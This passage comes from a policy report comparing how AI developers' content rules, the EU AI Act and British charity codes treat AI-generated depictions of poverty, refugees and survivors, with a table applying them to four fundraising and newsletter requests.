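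Rules against demeaning content mostly target hostility. Midjourney told users not to make disrespectful or abusive images. Adobe's rules for its generative tools prohibited content that attacks or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race or disability. These clauses would cover a picture that compared refugees to vermin, but it is much less clear that they cover one that presents them as pitiful. The tests of Midjourney and the contents of Adobe's stock library show that neither company prevented pitying pictures. Corvi and colleagues would count both kinds as harmful, because a picture can present a group as inferior without expressing hatred.

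None of the six companies had a specific clause on representative depictions. A developer could reasonably reply that it can't write a rule for every stereotype, and that a model with good judgement will do better than one following a long list of rules. OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

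The new version is based on faithfulness. Within firm limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This counts against quietly replacing the hungry child with a smiling one. It gives less guidance on details the fundraiser left out, such as whether the child has a mother beside her. Harm minimisation and care could both be reasons to include the mother, but the values don't mention the families whom the picture will represent and who didn't write the prompt.

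### Four requests under these rules

Applying the rules requires facts that prompts often leave out. This section assumes that the fundraiser and the newsletter editor work for a British charity that publishes on the open web, and that the office worker is acting privately. A fourth request comes from a charity that wants a film in which a photorealistic, AI-generated woman speaks a real survivor's words, much like the artificial witness in the UN's withdrawn video.

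The AI Act allows a more discreet label for works that are evidently artistic or fictional, but the Commission leaves the charity little room to claim it by calling its film creative. The Commission says the ordinary label applies when a deep fake is both informative and creative. It also doesn't allow the discreet label for realistic AI-generated scenes of the Holocaust posted on social media. A film that presents a survivor's account as true is informative in the same way. If the generated woman looks or sounds like the survivor, the film also uses an identifiable person's likeness, and a label can't replace her consent.

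| Request | Law | Charity rules | Developers' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic picture of an invented hungry child for an appeal | **Permitted** with a visible label under the AI Act. **No rule** in the Act against a stereotyped picture. | **Permitted** by the Fundraising Regulator if it doesn't mislead donors. Bond advises a drawn style and approval by the people depicted. | **Permitted**, but Google forbids deceiving people about who made it. **No specific rule** on how it portrays hungry families. |
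| Photo of a real homeless man, made thinner and given a sign | **No rule** in the AI Act against a private user's edit. Privacy or image rights may **forbid** publishing it, and Denmark's bill would do so without his consent, except for satire or social criticism. | **Forbidden** to charities under the 2006 code without his full understanding and permission. **No rule** for private users. | **Forbidden** by OpenAI if he hasn't agreed and viewers could take it for a real photo. |
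| First-person newsletter story by an invented woman who fled Sudan | **Permitted**, with an AI label unless the story is outside the public-interest rule or meets the conditions for human review. **No rule** in the AI Act that readers must learn she is invented. | **Permitted** as open fiction. **Forbidden** by the British fundraising code if it misleads donors. | **Permitted** as fiction. Anthropic **forbids** a fake persona that misleads readers about the source. |
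| Film in which a generated woman re-enacts a survivor's testimony | **Permitted** with the ordinary label, and with the survivor's agreement if viewers could identify her. **No rule** in the AI Act on whether a generated person should stand in for a witness. | **Permitted** with clear disclosure to donors. The 2006 code requires the survivor's permission to use her story, and Bond wants her to approve the result. | **Permitted** if viewers know what they are watching. Google **forbids** impersonating the survivor to deceive them. |
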